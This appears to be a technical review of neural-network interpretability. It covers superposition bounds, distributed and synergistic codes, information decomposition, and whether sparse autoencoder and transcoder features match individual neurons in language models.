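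If each readout is a single dot product, about k² log m coordinates are enough for a fixed ε. Each feature can be given a vector of length 1 so that the dot product of any two vectors is smaller than ε/k. At most k features can interfere with a given readout, so the total interference stays below ε. Random vectors with d coordinates of ±1/√d have dot products this small with high probability if d is around (k/ε)² log m. Since d grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

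The number of features a layer has room for depends heavily on how many are on at once. If each feature is either on or off, an error of up to ½ is harmless. For a layer of 3,072 coordinates, the width of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, the argument with random vectors then guarantees room for about 1.8 billion features if at most three are on at a time, and about 163,000 if at most four are. If five can be on, it guarantees only about 2,200, fewer than the 3,072 the layer could hold by giving each feature its own coordinate.

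Better-chosen vectors could improve these figures but couldn't remove the strong dependence on k. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear readout needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) coordinates when m is large enough compared with k. Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout doesn't help much. A method that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with the activations needs only about k log(m/k) coordinates, but a later layer can't do this search in one step. A layer can therefore store more features than the next layer can easily use.

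The requirement is less strict if the readout only has to work on typical inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, analyse this case for the ANDs of all pairs of m features. They draw the feature vectors from a Gaussian distribution and choose the k active features at random. Adding the readouts of a pair's two features gives roughly 2 if both are on, 1 if only one is and 0 if neither is, so comparing the sum with a threshold tests whether both are on.

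The number of coordinates needed now grows in proportion to k, because interference from randomly chosen features partly cancels. When log k is small compared with log m, this number is a constant times k log m, where the constant depends on the threshold and on what counts as success. The last column applies the paper's more detailed formulas to a million features with ten on at a time. These formulas are exact only in the limit of large k and m/k, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale.

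| Threshold | Required result | Constant | Coordinates for m = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.5 | Expected number of errors approaches zero | 16 | about 2,580 |
| Fixed at 1.5 | Chance of any error approaches zero | 8 | about 2,190 |
| Optimised | Expected number of errors approaches zero | 4 | about 1,520 |
| Optimised | Chance of any error approaches zero | 2 | about 1,370 |

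Raising the threshold above 1.5 helps because there are more chances for false alarms than for misses. In this example, only 45 pairs have both features on, while about 10 million have exactly one on. The criterion for success matters because errors cluster. If the readout for one feature is badly wrong, many pairs that include it are wrong too. A rare failure can therefore raise the expected number of errors without greatly changing the chance of having none.

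Li and colleagues count only the coordinates of the stored vector, although each of the roughly 500 billion pairs still needs its own readout unit. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, count the neurons and weights that do the computing. They prove that tasks such as computing a chosen list of m′ ANDs require at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters, although merely representing the results can take as few as log m′ neurons.

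The lower bound comes from counting the possible tasks. A network might have to output the ANDs in any of m′! orders, and it needs a different setting of its weights for each one. Telling these settings apart takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer of d neurons connected to another of the same size has d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, d² must be at least about m′ log m′. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to this limit, with about √m′ log m′ neurons. As Shi and colleagues emphasise, the lower bound is for an architecture that can learn any task in the family, at fixed depth and precision. A network built for one particular task may need fewer neurons.

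### What a real network would have to show

These results prove that superposition is possible, but they don't show how often networks trained on images or text use it. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their features were independent and were already separate numbers, and the task rewarded the network for keeping as many as possible. A language model only has to predict text, so it could ignore features that don't help with that.

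Even small networks don't always use superposition when it seems useful. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about networks with 50 ReLU neurons whose task was to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues found that such a network had a lower error than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the network's design had changed the task by mixing the features linearly, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

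Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, also in 2026, trained a network on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network served half the features and dropped the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors over all 100 features. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. So whether a layer dedicates neurons to features or shares them can depend on the error measure used in training.

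To demonstrate superposition in a real network, researchers would need a list of features that does not come from the neurons. They would have to show that one decoder recovers, to a stated accuracy, more of these features than the layer has neurons, and that the features' directions overlap. Finding polysemantic neurons would not be enough, since they can occur without superposition. Many features can also be read from random layers, so researchers would have to show either that the trained layer does better than an untrained one or, through an intervention, that later layers use the features. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish between showing that a feature is recoverable and showing that changing it affects the network's behaviour as expected.

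One learned feature that no single neuron represents is enough to show that a layer's features don't equal the sum of its neurons' features, even if the layer has more neurons than features. "Social security" may be such a feature in the language model that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

A search can also miss features that a layer represents, because the result depends on the decoder. Suppose two rare features share one coordinate by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If each is on with probability p, a ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% for p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the features are. A researcher who relied on linear probes could therefore wrongly conclude that the layer represents both features poorly.

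## Distributed codes and information that no single neuron carries

Features may share neurons because a layer has fewer neurons than features, as superposition proposes. But they can also share neurons when there are enough for each feature to have its own, as in the three-neuron layer. Widening a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the inventory reading becomes true.

### Two features in two neurons

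A layer with two neurons can encode two features, x₁ and x₂, each either on (1) or off (0). The simplest code gives feature 1 the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 the direction (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so the activations become h₁ = 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = 0.71(x₁ + x₂).

| Features on | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
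| 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 0 | 1.41 |

The layer has as many neurons as features, and the two feature directions are perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition. A later layer can recover both exactly, as x₁ = 0.71(h₁ + h₂) and x₂ = 0.71(h₂ − h₁). But each neuron responds to both features. Neuron 1 has the same activation when both are on as when neither is, and neuron 2 has the same activation for feature 1 alone as for feature 2 alone. Neither neuron separates inputs with a given feature from inputs without it, so the pooled list contains neither feature, although the layer represents both. ReLU neurons can't have negative activations, but adding a bias of 1 to each neuron would keep all the values positive and leave the code otherwise unchanged.

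In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) sets aside rotated codes as a trivial kind of distributed representation, because rotation doesn't change the geometry of the features. That is reasonable when looking for feature directions. Rotation matters more for the inventory reading, because the nonlinearity fixes which coordinates are neurons, and we can't rotate them back without changing what the layer computes.

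Mixing two inputs in one neuron can also be useful. Suppose a layer has to multiply x by y and its neurons square their inputs. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, two neurons are enough, one for the sum and one for the difference. Someone inspecting the first neuron would see it fire when x is large and also when y is large, and might call it polysemantic. A defender of the inventory reading could answer that x + y and x − y are the layer's real features, but this preserves the reading here only by choosing the features to fit the neurons.

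### Coloured shapes

Most of Olah's note is about neurons that are either on or off, and it uses examples that Thorpe published in 1989. Suppose a layer has to represent four colours and four shapes, which combine to make 16 coloured shapes.

A local code has 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. A later neuron can also add these neurons' activations to pick out any set of coloured shapes, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

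A compositional code has eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes. A red circle activates two of them, so the representation of the object is distributed, but each neuron still has one feature. The code can't distinguish a red circle with a blue square from a red square with a blue circle, because both pairs activate the same four neurons. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes a similar ambiguity that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, early advocates of distributed representations, noticed in the 1980s. If one group of neurons encodes a point's x coordinate and another its y coordinate, then when there are two points, it is unclear which x belongs to which y.

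A dense code has only four neurons and gives each coloured shape its own on-off pattern. Four neurons have exactly 16 patterns, so the layer can represent only one object at a time, and each neuron fires for eight of the 16. A later neuron can still detect a single coloured shape, but it often can't detect a colour. Suppose two red shapes have the patterns 0011 and 1100, and two blue ones have 0101 and 1010. With any weights, the later neuron's totals for the two red shapes add up to the same number as its totals for the two blue ones, so no threshold can accept both red shapes and reject both blue ones.

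The inventory reading holds for the local code if the features are coloured shapes, and for the compositional code if they are colours and shapes. For the dense code, it fails with any of these features and holds only if the features are arbitrary sets of eight objects. The first two results also depend on what counts as a feature. In the local code, adding the activations of the four red neurons gives a perfect detector of red, although no single neuron detects it. Olah doesn't think the code should count as having a "red" feature just because a linear probe can find one. If red did count as a feature, the inventory reading would fail even for the local code.

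Thorpe also described a mixed code, in which colours share one group of neurons and shapes share another. Green might activate neurons A and B, while a square might activate D and E. Each neuron then responds to a few features, and Olah finds it more natural to treat the combination A + B as the unit. He regards composition and superposition as competing uses of the same capacity. Four on-off neurons can represent four features that occur in any combination or 16 that never occur together, but not 16 that combine freely.

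### Adding up bits

The information reading requires the bits that each neuron carries about something to add up to the bits that the layer carries about it. Neurons 1 and 2 of the three-neuron layer were a counterexample, because each carried 0 bits about something but together they carried 1 bit about it. This can also happen when each neuron cleanly detects a single feature.

Suppose neuron A fires at "not", neuron B fires at "good", and the possible phrases are "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", all equally common. Let Y be whether the phrase is praise. Neither neuron alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it, because a phrase is praise exactly when only one of them fires. The same happens whenever A is a random bit and B = A XOR Y, where XOR is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

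If both neurons copy Y instead, each carries 1 bit, which makes 2 bits in total, but the pair still carries only 1.

In the coloured shapes example, the information reading can be true when the inventory reading is false, and vice versa. If all 16 coloured shapes are equally likely, identifying one takes 4 bits.

| Code | Neurons | Bits per neuron | Sum over neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
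| Local | 16 | 0.34 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Compositional | 8 | 0.81 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Dense | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The dense code is the only one of the three in which the neurons' bits add up exactly, but it is also the only one in which no neuron has a recognisable feature. In the other two codes, the neurons' information overlaps. For example, when the red-circle neuron fires, we already know that the blue-square neuron is silent.

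### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that A and B carry about Y into four parts. Redundant information is available from either neuron, each neuron may have unique information that the other lacks, and synergistic information is available only from both together. This gives three equations:

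I(A; Y) = redundant + unique to A
I(B; Y) = redundant + unique to B
I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Subtracting the first two from the third cancels the unique parts and leaves

I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y) = synergistic − redundant.

Synergy minus redundancy is 1 for the XOR pair and −1 for the two copies. The information reading holds for two neurons exactly when synergy and redundancy are equal, even if neither is zero. Classical information theory can give this difference but not its two components because, as *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023) points out, it has no concept of two sources carrying the same information.

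For example, let Y consist of two independent bits, and give each neuron four activation levels so that it can hold two bits. In one code, neuron 1 carries the first bit of Y and neuron 2 carries the second. In another, both neurons carry the second bit, and the first bit is the XOR of their remaining bits. In both codes, each neuron alone carries 1 bit about Y and the pair carries 2, so the sum over neurons equals the total. But in the second code, half of the information about Y can't be read from either neuron alone.

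We need a definition of redundancy to tell such cases apart, because there are three equations and four unknowns. One common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y). It gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for both codes, which is right for the second but wrong for the first, where the neurons have nothing in common. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn that this definition may not suit variables that aren't Gaussian. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but some of the properties they want are incompatible, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that no definition is best for every purpose. Any reported amount of synergy therefore depends partly on the definition used.

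### How many neurons one has to observe

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used the decomposition to ask how many neurons one must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information. With more than two neurons, there are many more kinds of piece. One piece might be available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together, for instance. Ehrlich and colleagues assign each piece a degree m, the smallest number of neurons that is enough to obtain it, which is 1 in this example. They define the layer's representational complexity as

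C = Σ (bits in the piece × m) / total bits.

If one bit is available from either neuron alone and another only from both together, C = (1·1 + 1·2)/2 = 1.5. If every piece of information is available from some single neuron, C is 1. C equals the number of neurons only if getting any of the information requires all of them.

The local code for 16 items has C = 1, and the dense code has C = 1.67. XOR applied to two neurons with eight activation levels each has C = 1.89, slightly below 2 because of how Ehrlich and colleagues define redundancy. The 1.67 also depends on that definition. One could reasonably expect C = 1 for the dense code, because its four bits are independent and add up exactly. They explain that identifying a label takes all four neurons, although fewer are enough for some of the information about it.

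Continuous activations make C difficult to measure in a trained network, because two different images almost never produce exactly the same activation vector. In principle, the vector therefore identifies the image, and so its label, even before training. To avoid this, Ehrlich and colleagues trained and analysed networks whose neurons had only four or eight activation levels. They also had to keep the layers tiny, because the number of kinds of piece grows from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six.

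Their first network recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had three layers of five neurons. With eight levels per neuron, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 95.1% on the test images. Averaged over 20 runs, C fell during training and was lower in each successive layer. A second network classified small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset with convolutional layers followed by small, fully connected ones. In its two five-neuron layers, C stayed level for about ten passes through the data and then dropped close to 1, and again it fell further in the later layer.

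The ten output neurons in the digit network formed a local code, with one neuron per digit, so the hidden layers might simply have come to resemble the output. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore also trained the network to output each digit as a binary number, a code with C = 1.46. C rose briefly in the hidden layers after about ten passes, then fell below 1.46.

This is evidence that training makes label information available from fewer neurons at a time, which supports the inventory reading for labels. It doesn't support the information reading, because C is also 1 when every neuron copies the same bit. C also measures only label information. If a layer separated 4s with open tops from 4s with closed tops, as the wide network in Gilboa and Gur-Ari's study did, C would not reflect the distinction, because both kinds have the same label.

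The results also vary with the data and the measure. Late in training, C was higher on test images than on training images, and the gap was particularly wide when the researchers shuffled the labels so that the network could only memorise them. A related measure by Reing and colleagues, which is easier to apply to large layers, fell only early in training and did not decrease from layer to layer.

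### Larger networks

Ehrlich and colleagues tried two ways of analysing layers with more than five neurons. In one, they analysed five randomly chosen neurons from a ten-neuron layer. C fell here too, but they consider the method unsound because it can err in either direction. It misses information that requires more than five neurons, and it may count information as synergistic when a neuron outside the sample carries it alone.

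Their other method merges neurons into groups of d and treats each group as one unit. The layer's true C lies between the value for the groups and d times that value. With ten neurons in five pairs, this narrows C to within a factor of two. With 3,072 neurons in five groups, the factor would be about 600, so even a measured value of 1 would only place C between 1 and about 600.

Their analysis also required discrete activations. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) extends the same treatment of redundancy to continuous variables, but doesn't reduce the number of pieces.

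Later studies of larger networks have used coarser measures. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, studied a layer of 250 ReLU neurons learning addition modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten groups and searched for the most synergistic and most redundant combinations of groups using O-information, which is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy among a set of variables and positive when the reverse is true. At first, redundancy was high and synergy low. Redundancy then fell as synergy rose, and synergy fell again as accuracy on unseen sums improved. This late fall resembles the fall in C, but O-information measures how the groups relate to one another, without reference to the right answer.

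Clauw and colleagues also trained only the most synergistic neurons, with the others set to zero. These neurons learned to generalise, but in some models the remaining neurons did not do much worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that synergy caused the generalisation.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy and redundancy between pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between words, in Gemma, Llama and Qwen language models. In a DeepSeek model, they used whole expert modules instead of heads. They recorded the size of each unit's output at every step of a 100-token response, then estimated how much information two units' current values jointly gave about their future values. Middle layers were relatively synergistic, while early and late layers were relatively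 redundant. Saved checkpoints from Pythia-1B, a smaller model, showed that this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged during it.

This suggests that training can increase synergy as well as reduce it, but it is little evidence about neurons. An attention head is a much larger unit, and the size of its output leaves out the direction, where features would be found on most accounts. The study also used the definition of redundancy that couldn't distinguish the two codes above. In an October 2026 survey of such work, Riedl and Rosas cited only Ehrlich and colleagues for applying the decomposition to large networks by sampling neurons, the method that Ehrlich and colleagues had rejected.

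Measuring only pairs may also miss much of the synergy. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average O-information of randomly drawn systems, which is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy, tends to minus infinity as the number of variables grows. With eight Gaussian variables, it took more than 1,000 draws to find one system in which redundancy dominated. Models with only pairwise interactions underestimated the synergy when fitted to random data. But a trained layer is not a random system, and the paper leaves open whether real systems are as synergistic as random ones.

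### Activations as a sum over features

Researchers who work on learned dictionaries often assume that each feature is a single number, that a dot product with the activation vector can approximately recover it, and that the activation vector is the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The third assumption doesn't follow from the first two.

Suppose a language model has 1,000 animal features in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. The 50 dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, so the "elephant" direction is a mixture of attributes. Some later neurons read the animal directions, for example to retrieve facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal might be a problem for someone with an allergy. The model therefore uses 1,050 features, all of which dot products can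 approximately recover. But when an elephant is present, the elephant term alone equals the whole vector, and the 50 attribute terms also sum to it, so adding all 1,050 terms gives twice the actual activation. Halving every term would correct the total, but the terms would no longer match the values that the later neurons read.

"Elephant" can arguably count as a separate feature even if it is only a sum of attributes and the model can't represent an elephant apart from its usual attributes. The reason is that some later neurons use that sum as a single variable. Describing those neurons in terms of attributes would take 50 connections instead of one, and describing a neuron that uses "size" in terms of animals would take 1,000. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how common such overlaps are. If they are common, no single list of features both includes everything that later layers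 use and adds up to the layer's activations, whether or not the features line up with neurons.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tested whether a sum over features could fail in another way, because two features together add something to the activations that neither adds alone. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its features. The second model had a linear part and a part that multiplied features together. It removed 23.4% of the error, and the linear part accounted for 95.5% of that correction and the products for 4.5%. Training the SAE and the added parts together lowered the error by 41.3% compared with the SAE alone, but the added parts made up about a third of the combined model's parameters.

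Most of what the second model recovered was therefore additive, and Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might have learned some of it. But more than half of the SAE's error remained even when everything was trained together, and the experiment doesn't show whether that remainder is additive too. The evidence that the products affect the model's behaviour is weak. Changing one component of the product part shifted the scores of formal and emotional words non-additively (p = 0.027), but Claflin had picked this component from 7,500 because it responded strongly to the same combinations of formality and emotion, and tested only one layer of one model.

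### What later layers can read

Trained networks probably use little XOR-like coding, because later blocks receive an MLP's activations only through weighted sums, first in the output matrix and then in their own input weights. No threshold on a weighted sum of A and B can separate the cases where they differ from the cases where they match, because the sums for 00 and 11 have the same total as the sums for 01 and 10. A later neuron couldn't separate the red shapes from the blue ones in the dense code for the same reason.

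A later block can recover the bit with two more neurons, since ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A) is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. But this also uses a layer of depth, and near the end of the network there may be none left, because next-word scores are, apart from normalisation, weighted sums of the final stream. This fits Ehrlich and colleagues' finding that C is lower in later layers. Such codes may also be hard to learn. Riedl and Rosas argue that when single neurons carry almost no information about the target, training provides little signal about how to adjust any one weight.

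It is also doubtful that XOR information counts as a feature of the layer that holds it. In the praise example, neuron A cleanly detects "not" and neuron B cleanly detects "good". It makes more sense to say that the next layer computes whether the phrase is praise than that this layer already represents it. Neurons can have synergistic information about a label simply because the network hasn't finished computing it.

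The rotated pair is still a counterexample to the inventory reading. A later neuron can read feature 1 from the rotated code with the weights (0.71, 0.71) as easily as from a single neuron with the weights (1, 0). Linear reading discourages codes that no weighted sum can decode, but it does not favor putting each feature on its own neuron.

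## Learned dictionaries compared with neurons in language models

Nobody has a list of the directions that later layers of a language model read, but sparse autoencoders and transcoders provide candidates. If one of these dictionaries contains a feature that the layer represents but no single neuron does, the inventory reading is false.

### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a small transformer with a single MLP block of 512 ReLU neurons. They then trained SAEs on 8 billion of the block's activation vectors. An SAE approximates each activation vector h as

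h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the size of the fⱼ, which keeps most of them at zero on any one input. The researchers set the number of features, m, to values from 512 to 131,072 and studied one dictionary of 4,096 in detail.

One feature in this dictionary fires on text in Arabic script. Such text makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron is nearly as specific to Arabic script, which appeared only once in total among the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. The feature's direction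 has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the rest of the network uses this direction.

This is a clear counterexample to the inventory reading in a trained model. The researchers found similar features for DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. They chose features that were easy to check, so the examples don't show how common such features are.

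They don't show that the layer has 4,096 features either. Of the dictionary's features, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. A larger dictionary also divides features more finely. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, while the one with 4,096 had three, which fired mainly on letters, on digits, and on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The number of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose, so it can't establish superposition by itself.

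Neurons may mix features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only at A, the model predicts A's word with certainty but otherwise guesses among three words. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires at both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Language models are trained to reduce this kind of loss, so training can favour the polysemantic neuron.

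### Rating typical features and neurons

Bricken and colleagues tested whether the typical feature was also clearer than the typical neuron by having one author rate 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. They drew examples from 11 equal intervals of each unit's activation range to avoid relying on the strongest activations alone. They considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means the annotator couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented.

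A test using Claude, a language model, gave a similar ranking. Claude described each unit, then used the description to judge which words the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also trained a dictionary on a version of the transformer with shuffled weights. Many of that dictionary's features fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The clearer features from the trained transformer therefore seem to depend on what the model learned, not only on patterns in the text.

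This is strong evidence about these 512 neurons, but weaker about larger models. Features in a layer with so few neurons may have to share them much more than features in a layer with ten thousand. The dictionary also didn't capture everything the layer does. When the SAE's approximation replaced the true activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

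### What the features leave unexplained

A critic might reply that someone could understand every feature and still be unable to explain a single neuron. For neuron i, the SAE's formula gives

hᵢ ≈ bᵢ + f₁d₁ᵢ + f₂d₂ᵢ + … + fₘdₘᵢ.

If most features involve as many neurons as the Arabic one, this sum has many unrelated terms, and the total need not have a meaning even if each term does. Here each neuron's activity is built from the layer's features, so the inventory reading, which builds those features from the neurons' features, has the order reversed.

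One answer is that explaining individual neurons is unnecessary. The rest of the network receives only the MLP output, so changes in neuron activations that leave the output the same can't affect what the model does. Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, has 10,240 neurons per layer but only 2,560 coordinates in its residual stream. The activations can therefore change along at least 7,680 independent directions without changing the output.

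In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report an experiment that supports this answer. They trained new MLPs of various widths to reproduce the output of one layer of this model. An MLP with an eighth as many neurons as the original explained about 85% of the output's variance, even though fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it. Two layers can therefore produce similar outputs with very different neurons.

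The neurons determine how the original layer computes its output, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. An SAE trained on activations may use some of its capacity to represent differences that never reach the rest of the network. Transcoders avoid this by reproducing the MLP output.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* whether learned dictionaries improve on neurons. They treated each MLP block as a dictionary that the model already contains, with the activations as feature strengths and the output vectors as feature directions. In one version, they set all but the ten largest activations on each token to zero. They tested neurons, SAEs and transcoders on SAEBench, a collection of tests designed for SAEs.

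The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The first row measures how well a language model can use a written description of a unit to predict when it fires. The second row gives the accuracy of classifiers that use a few units to detect a property of the text. The third row measures how well the units separate two associated properties, such as gender and profession.

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Untrained layer |
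|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from descriptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Detection of properties | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Separation of associated properties | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, neurons come close to the dictionaries, but so does a layer that has learned nothing, so the tests may be too insensitive to show a difference. The last row also shows that the output reading needs every neuron. The sum of the ten strongest contributions explains only 16% of the variance, so a description of those ten neurons omits most of what the layer writes.

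One of the paper's authors also judged 50 randomly chosen units of each kind, looking at each unit's ten strongest examples. They found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the top-ten version, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. Of the 27 transcoder patterns, 16 were superficial, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. SAE features had no clear advantage over neurons, unlike in the ratings by Bricken and colleagues. The two studies used different models and criteria, and the choice of examples probably also matters.

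The two methods can score similarly and still find different features. Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of transcoder features and neurons using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 16,384 transcoder features, 66% had a similarity below 0.3 with every neuron, and only 527 had a similarity above 0.9 with at least one. In a sample of the unmatched features, 28% responded to a recognisable concept. If the layer itself represents these concepts, its features don't equal the sum of its neurons' features. But the concepts may instead be a product of the transcoder, and Ye and colleagues could not fully distinguish between the two possibilities.

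### Transcoder features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this overlap further by comparing the units' input directions as well as their output directions. The models they studied have gated neurons, with activations hᵢ = f(gᵢ·x)(wᵢ·x). When such a neuron is strongly active, the gate gᵢ·x is usually positive and f barely changes it, so the activation is close to (gᵢ·x)(wᵢ·x). This product is large and positive for inputs along gᵢ + wᵢ, and large and negative for inputs along gᵢ − wᵢ. They therefore counted each neuron as two units, one for each sign. On each token, they kept only the strongest units, usually between 32 and 128.

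They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In most analyses, they required a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They searched for neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

In the second half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, neuron features made up 7% of one transcoder's dictionary but 53% of its activations, because they fired much more often than other features. The paper reports that over half of activations in late layers come from neuron features. With a threshold of 0.7, the average share over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and exceeded half for seven of them.

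Much of what these transcoders describe in late layers is therefore close to something a single neuron does. But neuron features aren't exact copies of their neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, possibly because it responded to only one of several things that activate the neuron.

A case study shows that results depend heavily on which features are chosen. Some features fire at particular character positions in a line of text, which can help a model predict line breaks. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest such features closely followed the activity of a single neuron. Looser criteria gave 142 candidates across all layers, of which only 27 were neuron features.

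### Faithfulness to the original layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that neuron features account for nearly all of a transcoder's match to the MLP's local computation. They tested this with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3 in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. It was still about 0.3 with only the neuron features, but about 0.05 with only the other features.

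However, this comparison favours neuron-like features, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose two equally active neurons read perpendicular directions and write perpendicular directions. Two neuron features reproduce their Jacobian exactly, while a single feature that reads both directions and writes both has a similarity to it of 0.71. Yet if the two neurons always fire together and equally strongly on real text, the single feature still predicts their combined output perfectly. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact, especially as the test covered only small changes to the input.

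They also replaced the MLP outputs with approximations and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. Using only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B changed the predictions a great deal, more than always using the average output did. After they trained a linear map to correct each layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those obtained with transcoders, although transcoders still reproduced the output vectors more accurately.

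Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The experiment shows that the pattern of strong activations contains much of the information needed to predict what the model will do. It doesn't show that the strongest neurons' original contributions are enough by themselves, because the correction changes every neuron's output vector.

### Phrases, early layers and weak activations

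Dictionaries have a clear advantage for specific phrases, such as "social security", which Gurnee and colleagues had found spread over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the single unit in the first six layers that best distinguished the phrase from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the example of ordinary text that activated that unit most strongly. It did for 75.6% of the phrases when the units came from one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, and for none when the units were neurons.

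The size of this advantage depends on the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% for a transcoder, 2.6% for a transcoder trained without one refinement, and 0.6% for neurons. The gap between the two transcoders suggests that the training method can determine whether a phrase gets its own feature.

The layer's neurons jointly encode the phrases. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, classifiers using one neuron had an average AUC of 0.89, and those using eight neurons had 0.99. AUC is the chance that a text with the phrase scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The neurons together reach this accuracy even though none of the selected neurons has its phrase as its strongest trigger, as would be expected if the layer used a distributed code.

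A layer with more neurons may need such codes less. Gemma 4 26B-A4B divides most of its neurons into 128 groups, called experts, and uses eight of them on each token. Each layer has about 90,000 neurons in these groups. For 20.1% of the phrases, the selected neuron's strongest example contained the phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence, since the model also differs from Gemma 3 4B in other ways.

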